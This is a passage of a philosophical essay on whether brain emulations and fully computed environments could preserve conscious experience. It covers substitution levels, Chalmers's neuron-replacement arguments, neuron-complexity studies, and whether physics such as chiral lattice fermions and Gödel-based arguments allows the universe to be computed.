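| Horgan | Conscious but wrong about space | Right about space, if conscious | Wrong about space, if conscious |
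| Chalmers | Conscious, and mostly right after a period of adjustment | Conscious and mostly right | Conscious, and mostly right after a period of adjustment |

McCabe and Lerchner think the loss occurs when the engineers replace her brain, whatever they do to the kitchen afterwards. Of the five, only Harnad thinks that emulating the kitchen as well could change whether there is any understanding in the machine. His verdict is also the hardest to apply to someone who has moved into an emulation. The scan copied a brain that had handled real oranges for decades, and it isn't obvious why her symbols should lose that history when the cameras are turned off.

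Horgan and Chalmers disagree only about how much she gets wrong. Suppose on her first morning in the emulation she picks up an orange and says she bought it yesterday. Both should say she is mistaken, because the orange she bought is still in the old kitchen. Ten years later she says the same about an orange from the emulated market. Chalmers can now say she is right, but Horgan has to say she is still wrong about where the orange is and where she is standing.

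## What does "the appropriate level of substitution" do in functionalist arguments?

The engineers who scanned the woman's brain had to decide how much detail to copy. They could have recorded only which neurons connect to which, or included the chemistry of every synapse (the junction between two neurons), or gone down to individual atoms. People who argue about emulated minds usually skip this decision by stipulating that the engineers worked at the appropriate level. This is convenient because nobody knows which level that is, but it makes a very cautious claim easy to confuse with a very ambitious one.

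### Saying yes to the doctor

Suppose a doctor offers you an artificial brain. According to what Marchal calls the *yes doctor* hypothesis, there is some level of description at which your parts could be replaced with functionally correct digital ones without you noticing any change in your experience. That level is your *substitution level*. A copy made at a finer level would also work, since it would include everything the coarser copy got right.

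Taken literally, the condition that you be "aware of no change" would be met even if you died on the operating table and a machine then imitated you. Marchal clearly means that you also survive, and he admits to relying on an everyday understanding of awareness that he calls grandmother psychology.

He assumes that the level exists but argues that nobody can know which level it is. He thinks no experiment with artificial brains or teleporters could prove the hypothesis. A replacement that reproduces your behaviour will say that it feels fine, whether or not the doctor copied enough to preserve your experience.

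Marchal's other reason comes from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent machine capable of enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Suppose you are such a machine, you are certain that everything you can prove is true, and you know exactly which program you are. You could then infer that this program never proves a contradiction. That would prove your own consistency, which the theorem rules out. So a consistent machine that is certain its proofs are true can't know which program it is. Since the doctor has to pick a program to install, Marchal treats the choice of level as a bet, and saying yes to the doctor as an act of faith.

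The theorem is less of an obstacle than this suggests. It limits what an ideally accurate reasoner can prove about itself, but the doctor might still know the patient's program. The patient might also have good evidence short of proof, and nobody has more than that for an anaesthetic. The problem with the patient's reports is more serious because it affects the doctor too.

### Replacing one neuron at a time

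Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, tries to avoid that problem by arguing that a copy with the right organisation would have the right experiences. As in his account of implementation, a system's organisation is the pattern in which its parts affect one another. Under his principle of *organisational invariance*, if a system is conscious, any other system with the same organisation, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same kind. The grain is fine enough if a description at that level determines how the system is disposed to behave. Chalmers thinks a description of the neurons is probably enough, and a coarser one might be too.

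He defends the principle by supposing that it is false, so that a robot could have your organisation, with a chip in place of every neuron, and experience nothing. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip that receives the same electrical and chemical signals and sends on the same signals in response.
2. The surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can now communicate digitally, without any chemistry between them.
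3. This continues until only chips are left. Your organisation and behaviour stay the same throughout.
4. You were conscious at the start and the robot at the end is not, so your experience either disappeared at one particular replacement or faded gradually.
5. If it disappeared suddenly, swapping a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, could switch a whole field of experience on and off. No known law of nature has jumps like that.
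6. If it faded, there is somebody halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game Joe experiences a tepid pink, but he says and judges that the players' uniforms are bright red. He reasons perfectly well, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences.
7. Both outcomes are hard to believe, so the experience probably doesn't go away, and the robot is conscious.

John Searle suggested that the patient might notice himself going blind while hearing his own voice report a red object. Chalmers answers that the thought "I'm going blind" would have to correspond to something in the patient's brain, but the brain's organisation has not changed.

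The robot might still see blue where you see red, so Chalmers adds a second argument. He divides the replacement into ten stages. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so at some stage replacing a tenth of the brain must make a noticeable difference. The surgeon installs the chips for that tenth beside the neurons they copy, with a switch between the two. Each flip of the switch would change the colour you see when you look at an apple, but you would never remark on it, because your functional organisation would be the same as if nobody had touched the switch. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that the colour doesn't change. He offers both arguments as reasons to think the alternatives implausible under the actual laws of nature, not as proofs.

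In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen resists the first argument partly by appealing to vagueness about consciousness. One could say, for example, that there is no fact about whether some people in the middle of the series are conscious, and so no fact about whether they are mistaken.

Another weakness of the switch argument is that it hardly depends on neurons. Suppose the device beside your brain is a gigantic look-up table that gives the same outputs as the neurons for every possible history of inputs. You still wouldn't report anything odd when the switch was flipped. Chalmers can reply that the table isn't organised like the neurons, but his reason for denying that the colour changed was that you would have noticed, and you wouldn't notice this change either. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar uses a version of the switch argument to defend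 a broader conclusion, that only the way a brain's outputs depend on its inputs matters to experience. Someone who wants to limit the argument to neurons has to explain why it doesn't extend to the table. They could say that noticing is a process inside the replaced part, and that the table doesn't carry it out.

### Some level, or this level

Write $S(L)$ for the claim that a functionally correct digital replacement at level $L$ would preserve a person's experience. Functionalists move between two claims:

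$$\text{weak: } S(L) \text{ for some level } L, \qquad \text{strong: } S(\text{neurons}).$$

The strong claim implies the weak one, but not the other way round. If only an atom-by-atom emulation would work, the weak claim is true and the strong one is false.

Chalmers's principle isn't equivalent to either. Mogensen points out that it is a conditional, so it could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the required organisation. Chalmers accepts this, saying that if no chip can do what a neuron does, then no silicon system has the brain's organisation and the principle doesn't apply to silicon. If glial cells, the brain's other main kind of cell, turn out to matter, he will add them to the organisation and replace them too. In *Against functionalism*, a dialogue posted on LessWrong, one speaker grants that functionally identical parts would preserve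 experience, but asks why anything except another neuron should be functionally identical to a neuron.

A replacement at a given level therefore works only if a digital system can do what the brain does at that level, and if a system that does this has the experiences. Laboratory work bears mainly on the first condition, while Chalmers's arguments are about the second.

| Claim | Who relies on it | What would count against it |
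|---|---|---|
| A digital copy at some level, however fine, would preserve experience | Marchal | A process that affects experience and that no program can reproduce |
| A copy that fits on a computer we could build would do so | Anyone planning to emulate brains | Abilities that appear only in models too large to run |
| A copy of each neuron's response to its inputs would do so | Anyone planning to emulate brains from neurons alone | Behaviour that depends on signals such a copy leaves out |

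This invites the objection that the phrase "appropriate level" makes functionalism impossible to refute. Suppose a surgeon replaces part of a patient's visual cortex with chips, and the patient says that the colours have gone. A functionalist can answer that the chips were too crude. This is a fair defence of the weak claim, which does not imply that those particular chips would work. But a functionalist could give the same answer after every failed operation, so no number of failures could refute the claim.

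The weak claim has content, since anyone who thinks consciousness depends on physics that no program can reproduce has to deny it, but it is very hard to test. The strong claim could be shown to be false, because models of neurons that leave out something important will eventually predict the wrong behaviour. Functionalists deserve criticism when they argue for minds in silicon by talking about neurons, fall back on "some level" when a neuroscientist objects, and then return to plans for scanning brains.

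Success would be almost as hard to interpret as failure. Chalmers says that somebody could in principle try his switch, and that we already know the subject would report a constant red. He admits that this wouldn't be proof, but he thinks it would be hard to dispute.

### A brain the size of a galaxy

Marchal needs only the weak claim. His generalised brain (everything the computer has to emulate) can be as big as the Milky Way. He adds in a note that it could be the entire universe, if a Turing machine can emulate the universe perfectly.

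In April 2019 Marchal objected to the idea that one particular program generates the physical world, because it would push the substitution level so low that the only possible artificial brain would be the whole universe. Brent Meeker replied that he had a similar reservation about Marchal's own theory, since it seemed to require a level that included the environment, or at least a representative local sample of it. Marchal (2019) agreed, but considered this an advantage. Other computationalists usually assume a high level, such as the network of neurons, whereas his reasoning would still work if the level were string theory applied to the whole universe and calculated to $10^{10^{100}}$ decimal places. Because he assumes less than they do, whatever he proves also holds under their assumptions.

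This is logically correct, since an argument that holds for every level holds for this one too. But it leaves Marchal with less reason to accept the assumption. People are inclined to say yes to the doctor because they picture a device inside the skull, with the rest of the body and the hospital still there to show that it works. Hardly anyone has an intuition about surviving the replacement of a galaxy. Marchal concedes in the same message that so low a level would make mechanism, his name for the hypothesis, wrong for all practical purposes and would contradict the evidence for it, in which he includes evolution and molecular biology. So he evidently believes that the level is much higher, even though his reasoning doesn't require it.

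Marchal's thought experiments begin with an ordinary brain in an ordinary skull, an assumption he says he will remove later. This creates a problem, because the teleported traveller's diary can differ from an outside observer's only if somebody is outside the part that the machine copies. Nobody is outside a generalised brain the size of the universe. Marchal can reply that his program that runs every program would emulate universes too, so nobody has to build a teleporter for one. But the reason for thinking that delays and relocations make no difference to the traveller came from the cases with an ordinary brain.

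If Meeker was right about the environment, the engineers replaced more of the woman when they emulated both her brain and her kitchen than when they emulated her brain alone. They would then also need an appropriate level of substitution for the orange.

### What a correct copy has to match

A chip is a correct replacement for a neuron if the rest of the brain receives the same signals from it, and an emulated brain is correct if it moves the hands as the original would have done. In both cases, something outside the replacement determines what it has to get right. A closed emulation of the brain and the kitchen together has nothing outside it to determine this.

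The toy room has the same problem. A replacement for the controller alone is correct if it gives the right setting for each of the four temperatures, but that test no longer applies when the room is replaced too. The six-position wheel reproduces every temperature in the run, and the three wires also reproduce the two states that the run never reaches. Each is correct at some level of description, but nothing outside the room requires one level rather than another.

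Chalmers would look at the internal organisation instead. However, he decides how finely to describe it by asking what determines behaviour, and a closed emulation as a whole doesn't behave. We can still ask what determines the woman's behaviour *within* the emulation, such as when she reaches for the orange. This standard is sensible, but it keeps her old interface as the boundary even though both sides are now program. Someone who counts the kitchen as part of her generalised brain has given up that boundary.

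According to *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, whether one system duplicates another always depends on a model that specifies which properties are relevant. One of its examples is a forest fire, modelled as a grid in which each cell is empty, a tree or a burning tree, and a tree catches fire if a neighbouring tree is burning. Relative to this model, a computer that applies the rules simulates the fire. A second burning forest duplicates the fire, because the forest has the properties in the model and heat spreads through it as the model describes. Neither has to reproduce the first forest's leaves, because the model doesn't include them.

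We could test a proposed model of a brain in a body by seeing whether the copy behaves normally. For the closed emulation, if we also give up her old interface, the substitution level is defined only by the requirement that experience stay the same. "A functionally correct copy at the substitution level" then means little more than a copy that is correct in every respect that matters to experience. Such a copy would preserve experience almost by definition, but this doesn't help the engineers make one.

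### How much there is in a neuron

The strong claim is easier to investigate because we can ask how much computing it takes to match a neuron. Early models represented a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. Real neurons in the cortex receive thousands of inputs spread over branches called dendrites, and inputs that arrive close together affect one another.

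In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) investigated how large an artificial network has to be to match one cortical neuron. They fed random input patterns to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They then trained networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the model's voltage and its spikes, the brief pulses a neuron uses to signal to others.

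They first tried the method on a simple point neuron with 100 inputs. A network with a single hidden unit, given the last 80 milliseconds of input, predicted its spikes almost perfectly. None of the ordinary fully connected networks they tried fit the pyramidal cell well. They needed a network designed for signals that unfold over time, with seven layers of 128 channels each. It accounted for 94.6% of the variance in the cell's voltage. For spikes it scored 0.9911, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike higher than one without. Guessing would score 0.5.

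Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which pass a current that depends on the local voltage and lasts for tens of milliseconds. In an earlier version of the preprint, Beniaguev and colleagues reported that a network with one hidden layer was enough to match the cell model when these receptors were removed from it.

ELSC, the Hebrew University research centre where the team worked, summarised the 2021 result in *In the Spotlight* as about 600 to 900 point neurons for one cortical neuron. The top of that range fits the network's size of 896 units (7 × 128). If all 86 billion neurons in a human brain needed that many, an emulation would have about 77 trillion units, though this is a rough figure because many neurons are of other types.

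These results count against emulating a brain as a network of simple points, one per neuron. But the trained network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the cell model, which involves thousands of equations, so a model can leave out much of the electrical detail and still predict the output well.

It is less clear that the network is a functionally correct replacement. It matched a model rather than a living cell, and the model covers the cell's electrical responses but not the slower chemical changes by which synapses learn. Small error rates also add up, since a false alarm rate of 0.2% per millisecond would add about two spurious spikes a second. Whether that would affect a brain depends on how much of a neuron's complexity the brain uses, which ELSC leaves to future work.

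Reproducing a whole circuit may take less detail than the complexity of its individual cells would lead one to expect. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, mentions a 2018 study by Anton Arkhipov and colleagues in which an extremely simplified model of a cortical circuit did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. Engineers have also made some progress with chemical signaling. According to *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, Keene and colleagues in 2020 connected an electronic device made of organic material directly to dopamine cells. The resulting half-living, half-artificial synapse changed its strength in response to dopamine. A chip like the ones in Chalmers's story would need to handle many such signals.

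### Whether the brain has a level to copy

In the LessWrong post *Is the mind a program?*, McLean separates two theses that correspond roughly to the weak claim and a feasible one. *Theoretical* computational functionalism is the thesis that a simulation of a brain would be conscious if it were accurate enough, however much accuracy that took. The *practical* version is that a coarser simulation, running at normal speed on a classical computer that fits on the surface of the Earth, would have the same experience as the brain. This requires a description of the brain that is simple enough to run, contains everything relevant to experience, and is *causally closed*, meaning that its present state is enough to predict its next state without the details it leaves out.

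The toy room shows how a description can fail to be closed. Suppose we record only whether the room is cold ($T$ is 0 or 1) or warm ($T$ is 2 or 3), and whether the heating is on. A cold room with the heating on stays cold if $T$ was 0, but becomes warm if $T$ was 1. The coarse description doesn't distinguish these cases, so we can't use it to predict whether the room will stay cold.

McLean thinks that a description of which neurons are firing fails in the same way. One example, from a 2022 article by the philosopher Rosa Cao, is ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Waves of ATP also carry signals between cells. Outside cells, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits firing and makes us sleepy. Inside neurons, it helps produce other signals, some of which affect how much neurotransmitter a neuron releases. An emulation could track ATP, but ATP's movement depends on other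 things, such as ion channels and small changes in temperature. McLean expects the list of things to track to keep growing until the program is too big to run.

Commenters pointed out that no useful description is perfectly closed. One commenter's laptop had a wiring fault that affected its behaviour, though nobody would include the fault in a description of the software. McLean accepts that closure comes in degrees. Another commenter suggested that fluctuations in ATP might be just noise, or that a little extra code might reproduce any useful effect they have.

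For the toy room, extra code that stores the previous coarse state is enough to distinguish the two cold rooms. If the heating has just come on, $T$ must be 0 and the room will stay cold for another step. If the room was already cold with the heating on, $T$ must be 1 and the room is about to become warm. This method also works for every other state, so the program makes no mistakes after the first step, although it never records a temperature. A description that leaves out something important may therefore need only a small addition.

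McLean replied that so many mechanisms might matter that at least one of them probably does. Suppose there are 20, each with an independent 10% chance of mattering. The chance that at least one matters is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. But a commenter had noted that a mechanism makes emulation impractical only if simulating it takes a lot of computation. If only one in ten of the mechanisms that matter takes that much, the chance that there is at least one such mechanism falls to $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. These invented numbers illustrate how heavily the argument depends on the computation each mechanism requires, which can't be determined from a list of mechanisms alone.

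### What evolution could afford

McLean also argues that there was no selection pressure to separate software from hardware, because no brain has ever had to run its mind on a different machine. Chirimuuta turns this into a more detailed argument about energy. She calls a system *practically medium independent* if a formal description that accounts for everything we have observed it do could feasibly run on a fundamentally different material. She argues that brains are unlikely to meet this condition.

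Chirimuuta illustrates this with a person signalling with one arm. If the arm can only be up or down, each position conveys one bit. If onlookers can distinguish 16 angles, each position conveys four bits, but the code then depends on what arms in particular can do. In a practically medium-independent brain, most physical details would be irrelevant to its function, so the brain would not be using them to carry information. Nervous tissue takes a lot of energy to grow and run, and Chirimuuta thinks such a wasteful brain couldn't have evolved. A human brain runs on about 17 watts, while a large computing cluster can use around two million. She infers that human-like intelligence, including consciousness, isn't feasible on digital hardware.

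But a system can use its material efficiently and still be easy to imitate. Chirimuuta herself says that analogue computers exploit their materials more fully than digital ones, but that most are still practically medium independent. Noise also limits how precise a copy needs to be. If onlookers can distinguish only 16 angles, a copy needn't reproduce the arm's position to a thousandth of a degree. To settle the matter, someone would have to estimate how much computing the chemistry of a neural circuit requires, which Chirimuuta lists as work still to be done.

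She also objects to philosophers who say that the brain's computations could run on any material in principle. She calls this an "empty claim", because formal systems are independent of their material by definition. It leaves open whether the brain implements such a system, and whether anything else feasibly could. In reply to earlier criticism of this kind, Zoe Drayson had argued that the properties of neural tissue explain how it computes, but that computing just is implementing a formal system and so doesn't inherently depend on those properties. Drayson's reply supports the view that a computation isn't tied to one material, but it doesn't show that anyone could build the alternative. If emulating a brain took a data centre the size of Asia, to use Chirimuuta's example, the woman's engineers would have to give up, but Marchal's reasoning would be unaffected.

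### Chemistry as a means or as an ingredient

Cao and the philosopher Ned Block both emphasise biology, but Pelczar points out that they give it different roles. Cao holds that only biological material can perform the functions that a mind requires. A functionalist can accept this by setting the substitution level at or near the molecules. Block, who defended his view again in 2025, holds that biology contributes something that isn't a function, so an artificial brain could carry out every algorithm that yours does and still not be conscious. Pelczar calls this *organicism*, a form of what others call biological naturalism. It denies that a digital replacement would work at any level, so it contradicts both the weak claim and the strong one.

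Block's evidence is that the only systems we are sure are sentient all process information mainly by converting electrical signals into chemical ones and back. This is a reason for caution, but those systems have much else in common, including ancestry, and the evidence doesn't show that the chemistry matters apart from what it does. Chalmers's fading argument is directed at views like Block's. If experience requires the chemistry itself, Joe loses his experiences as the surgeon removes it, but nothing he thinks or says reflects the loss.

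A commenter on *Against functionalism* uses everyday cases to argue that the level is coarse. Alcohol, caffeine and fever alter the chemistry of neurons throughout the brain, and people can lose large regions of the brain, yet they remain conscious. This is good evidence that consciousness doesn't depend on exact chemical values. It is weaker evidence that a system could be conscious without the chemistry, because a drunk person's neurons still have it. Alcohol and fever also change what experience is like. If the engineers' emulation left the woman feeling permanently feverish, she would be conscious, but they would not have found her substitution level.

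## Can a complete environment be computed?

Every version of the kitchen story so far depends on the engineers being able to write a program for the room, the orange and the weather outside. If nature does something that no program can reproduce, they may fail however good their model of the brain is. This would also be a problem for a Platonist who claims that a program's history could exist without a machine, because there might be no program whose history is the woman's world.

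### Versions of the thesis

Sandberg and Bostrom base brain emulation on the physical Church-Turing thesis, but writers use that name for claims of different strength. In *Remarks on the Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, Aaronson gives a falsifiable version, in which Turing machines can compute everything that anyone can actually compute in the physical universe. This claim is about devices, and it would be false if somebody built a machine that solved the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether any given program ever stops.

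An environment could do something uncomputable even if nobody could use it as a calculator, so the engineers need a claim about physical processes. In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, Aaronson states that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy, at least probabilistically, given enough information about the process's initial state.

In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stricter principle, that a universal machine working by finite means can simulate every finite physical system *perfectly*. He pointed out that Turing machines can't do this in classical physics, because a classical system has a continuum of possible states, too many for each to have its own finite input. He described a universal quantum computer and argued that quantum theory is compatible with the principle if the universal machine is a quantum computer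 of this kind.

*Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) defines the thesis for any universe. The thesis holds for a universe if a program can compute the universe's state after any number of steps, given its initial state. The definition includes no accuracy requirement because Wolpert's universes have separate, countable states and change in steps.

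| Version | Does the emulated kitchen need it? |
|---|---|
| No device computes more than a Turing machine | No, since nobody has to use the kitchen as a calculator |
| A program can approximate any process as closely as you like | Yes, if the environment is to be complete |
| A universal machine can simulate any finite system perfectly | Only if experience depends on unlimited precision |
| A classical computer can do it without an enormous slowdown | Only if the engineers have a budget |

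### The next state and the long run

A world can be computed step by step even if its long-term behaviour can't always be predicted. In Conway's Game of Life, a program can work out each cell's next state from its current state and its number of live neighbours. But no program can determine for every pattern whether it will ever settle down, and you may have to watch a pattern forever to find out.

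No general method can predict what every pattern in Conway's Game of Life will eventually do. Some pattern in Life can carry out any computation, so such a method could also determine whether any program stops. Turing showed that no program can do this. If one could, someone could write a second program that runs the first on the second program's own code and then does the opposite of what is predicted, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong either way. Each state of the grid can still be computed from the previous one without solving the halting problem.

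This kind of undecidability also requires unlimited space. The toy room has eight states, so it must repeat itself within eight steps, and you can answer any question about its future by following it until then. The same method works in principle for a Life grid of 100 by 100 cells, but the grid has $2^{10{,}000}$ states, so nobody could carry it out. The woman's server has finite memory, so if it takes no input and runs a deterministic program, no question about its long-run behaviour is undecidable in this sense.

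### Quantities with infinitely many digits

Most physical theories describe positions and speeds by real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why Turing machines can't compute most functions. A finite string of symbols specifies each machine, so all the machines fit in a numbered list, but there are too many functions for any list. There are also too many real numbers for any list, so if the exact position of the orange is a real number, almost certainly no program generates all its digits.

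A simple chaotic rule shows how much this matters. The rule takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops the digits before the point, and repeats. In binary, each step moves the digits one place to the left, so even a tiny difference at the start eventually becomes a large one. Calculating the result to 10 binary places after 100 steps requires the first 110 places of the starting number. Any finite run to a given accuracy needs only a finite number of places. So real numbers can rule out an exact emulation, or one that tracks its target forever, but not an emulation of one morning to a stated accuracy.

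The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder objected that a grid of bits can't reproduce the continuous symmetries of nature, such as the one in relativity that makes the laws the same for all steadily moving observers. Aaronson, in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, replied that research on quantum gravity suggests a bounded region holds a finite amount of information, perhaps $10^{69}$ qubits (two-level quantum systems) per square metre of its surface. If so, the continuous symmetries would be approximate descriptions of something finite. The observable universe would hold about $10^{122}$ qubits, and a classical computer could simulate it to high precision in about $2^{10^{122}}$ steps.

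Hossenfelder replied below the post that she hadn't claimed it was impossible, only that it is hard to show it can work and that nobody currently knows how. That is fair, since the finite count comes from theoretical arguments about black holes and not from a finished theory. But it means that continuous symmetries in the physics we know aren't evidence of something uncomputable.

### A wave that no program can follow

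In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found an obstacle that looks more serious. Using the standard equation for waves in three dimensions, they constructed a wave whose initial amplitude a program can compute everywhere. One unit of time later, the amplitude is still continuous, but no program can compute it.

The construction depends on focusing. Suppose the wave starts at rest, has amplitude $f(r)$ at distance $r$ from a centre, and travels one unit of distance in one unit of time. The amplitude at the centre at time $t$ is then

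$$f(t) + t\,f'(t),$$

where $f'$ is the slope of $f$. A program may be able to compute a function but not its slope. For example, give every program $n$ its own short stretch of the line. If the program stops after $s$ steps, draw a ripple there with height $2^{-(2n+s)}$ and width $2^{-(n+s)}$. If it never stops, leave the stretch flat. To know $f$ to within $2^{-k}$, you only have to run each program for $k$ steps, because a ripple from any later stop would be too low to matter. But the slope in the middle of the stretch is about $2^{-n}$ if the program ever stops and 0 if it doesn't. Anyone who could compute all the slopes could solve the halting problem.

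Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied in 2002 that the result depends on what you count as knowing the initial wave. A program can compute the later wave if you have the initial wave's slope as well as its amplitude, or if you compare waves by an average over space that takes account of slope, much as a wave's energy does. They thought the example probably wouldn't help anyone build a wave computer more powerful than a Turing machine. This seems right, because the ripple for a program that stopped after a million steps would be narrower than $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ of a unit, and air has no waves on that scale. The example doesn't stop the engineers if they specify the slopes of the sound waves in the kitchen.

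### Chance

Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for some events, such as when a particular atom decays. A program can't predict those events, so the emulated kitchen will soon differ from the one the engineers copied. The engineers can still *sample*, which means drawing random numbers with the right odds and following one history, or they can compute every outcome with its weight, in line with the many-worlds interpretation, in which every outcome occurs. If the toy room also had a window that blew open with even odds at each step, sampling ten steps would take ten coin tosses, while computing every outcome would produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ histories.

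The choice affects what happens in the emulated world as well as how much computation it needs. Sampling gives the woman one morning, whereas computing every branch produces a vast number of mornings, and a computationalist would presumably have to say that somebody experiences each of them.

A reader asked Aaronson whether we could tell if nature's randomness came from a very good deterministic generator. Aaronson thought we plausibly could, because by Bell's theorem the generator would need faster-than-light signals to coordinate the results for distant entangled particles. In an emulation, the server can read its records of both particles before assigning a result to either. The emulated speed of light doesn't limit its access to memory. So an emulation can have the right statistics even though chance prevents exact prediction.

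### Three hundred two-level systems

A classical computer generally needs $2^n$ *amplitudes* to describe $n$ two-level quantum systems completely. Amplitudes are complex numbers whose squared sizes give the probabilities. Two systems need four amplitudes, for the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11. Three hundred systems need about $2 \times 10^{90}$, and an orange contains far more than 300 atoms, something like $10^{25}$.

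The obstacle here is the time and memory the computation would need. A quantum computer could hold the 300 systems in 300 qubits, and Aaronson notes that a classical computer can do whatever a quantum computer can, though it may be exponentially slower. Engineers might be unable to run the program, but that isn't a problem for anyone who thinks nobody has to run it.

### Left-handed particles on a grid

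The Standard Model is physicists' theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity. Its matter particles, such as electrons and quarks, are *fermions*, and they are *chiral*, which means the theory treats their left-handed and right-handed forms differently. The weak force acts only on the left-handed ones. A complete emulation of a kitchen would need to include that force, because it causes a few potassium atoms in an ordinary orange to decay every second.

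To compute with such a theory, physicists usually replace continuous space and time with a grid of spacing $a$. They can estimate how fast a wave $\psi$ changes at a point $x$ from its values on either side:

$$\frac{\psi(x+a) - \psi(x-a)}{2a}.$$

Subtracting one neighbour of a point from the other gives zero for a constant wave, 1, 1, 1, 1, as it should. But it also gives zero for 1, −1, 1, −1, because the two neighbours of any point are equal. The grid therefore contains an extra particle that moves like the real one, and making the grid finer doesn't remove it. In four dimensions the wave can alternate or not in each direction, so one particle becomes $2^4 = 16$. Half of these have the opposite handedness, which cancels the difference between left and right required by the theory.

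According to *Bosonization versus the Nielsen-Ninomiya theorem* (2026), the theorem in its title means roughly that any reasonable version of the fermion equation on a grid either violates the standard chiral symmetry or produces extra massless particles. Kenneth Wilson removed the extra particles by adding a term that is zero for the constant wave and very large for the alternating one, but the term also mixes left with right. Physicists later found *overlap fermions*, which have an exact but slightly modified chiral symmetry on the grid. That left the problem of *gauge invariance*, the requirement that physical results not depend on arbitrary choices in describing the force fields. The calculation contains a phase, an angle that someone has to choose consistently for every possible field.

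Martin Lüscher did this for the simplest kind of force, the kind that includes electromagnetism. *Exactly Solvable 1+1d Chiral Lattice Gauge Theories* (2026) constructs such theories for a world with one dimension of space. *Gauge field flow for chiral gauge theories on a disk boundary* (June 2026) describes a general and fully satisfactory formulation as elusive.

A few months later, in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, Craig (2026) compared fermions on finer and finer grids to fix the phase for a class of theories that includes the Standard Model. Craig calls the result a candidate definition of the Standard Model. In *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, Witten (2026) credits Craig with overcoming the difficulties and gives a variant. The variant keeps the force fields on a grid, fills them in smoothly between the grid points, and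 leaves the fermions in continuous space, so the extra particles never arise.

Witten says a computer could do this calculation in principle, but not in practice by the usual Monte Carlo methods. Those methods draw field configurations at random with probabilities proportional to their weights, which fails here because the weights aren't positive numbers. Hsu (2026) independently proposed the same approach in *The Standard Model on a finite bosonic lattice with continuum Weyl fermions* and also has no practical Monte Carlo algorithm. Hsu leaves open whether the results converge as the grid for the force fields becomes infinitely fine.

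These proofs are very new, and other physicists may still find mistakes in them. If they hold, one of the best-known technical objections to computing the Standard Model becomes mainly a question of how much computing power it would take. If they don't, grids might not work, but Aaronson argued before Craig's work that such a failure would reveal little about whether another method could succeed.

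A commenter called Moshe raised a problem that is harder to dismiss. A single run of a grid calculation looks quite unlike nature, and physicists get the answer by statistically analysing many runs, so no single run is a world someone could live in. Aaronson replied that this might be just an implementation detail. But an emulation has to reproduce the target's states and transitions, and an average over many runs doesn't reproduce the woman's morning moment by moment. The engineers would need a method that follows a quantum state through time. Stephen Jordan, Keith Lee and John Preskill have shown how a quantum computer could do this for simpler theories, but they had not yet done so for the full Standard Model when Aaronson wrote.

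### An argument from Gödel

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, claim that no program could simulate the universe, whatever its cost. They argue as follows:

1. A computable theory of quantum gravity would be a formal system, with axioms that a program can list and mechanical rules of inference. Spacetime itself would follow from the axioms.
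2. The system would be consistent and able to express arithmetic. By Gödel's theorems, it couldn't prove every truth it can express, and it couldn't prove its own consistency. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski's, it couldn't define truth for its own language.
3. Some of the unprovable truths are physical facts, such as which microscopic state a black hole is in.
4. These facts must have some ground, so nature contains something non-algorithmic. They represent it by adding a "truth predicate" that no program can list.
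5. A simulation is an algorithm and would leave these facts out, so the universe can't be one.

Redden (2025) objects in *Provability vs. Execution* that the argument confuses what a system can prove with what an algorithm can carry out. The Game of Life runs although some questions about it are undecidable. Undecidability would stop a program from simulating nature only if getting from one state of nature to the next required solving an undecidable problem, and nobody has found a process that does. Redden's comment is a short preprint by an independent author, but the objection is elementary and correct. If you added the rules of the toy room to the axioms of arithmetic, Gödel's theorem would apply to the combination, but the heating would still come on when the table specifies.

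Faizal and colleagues cite proofs that no algorithm can decide in general whether a quantum material has a gap between its lowest energy and the next, or whether a system of many particles settles into thermal equilibrium. These proofs concern idealised systems of unlimited size, so they don't show that a finite environment can't be computed. For any finite model with computable parameters, a program can calculate the energy levels as accurately as you like.

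They also appeal to Gregory Chaitin's theorem, which they take to mean that the theory can't decide any sentence above a certain complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that prints it. As stated, the claim is false. The theory proves infinitely many sentences, and only finitely many have a complexity below any given bound, so it must prove some above the bound. Chaitin's theorem is about statements such as "this string has a complexity of more than a million", which the theory can't prove for any string once the number is large enough.

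The argument that something non-algorithmic could still be understood relies on J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, who argued that human mathematicians can see truths that no formal system proves. This premise is disputed. In *Can computers become conscious?*, a reply to Penrose, Aaronson (2016) disagrees with him about Gödel. The usual objection is that we can see that a system's unprovable sentence is true only if we know the system is consistent, and for a complicated system we often don't. Computationalists also have reason to reject the premise because it already implies that minds aren't computations.

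Penrose has a better candidate for uncomputable physics. According to Aaronson, he points to a paper by Robert Geroch and James Hartle about versions of quantum gravity that add up contributions from all possible four-dimensional shapes. No program can decide in general whether two such shapes are equivalent. Mateus Araújo, one of Aaronson's readers, replied that this would make one way of calculating the answer uncomputable, but another way might work.

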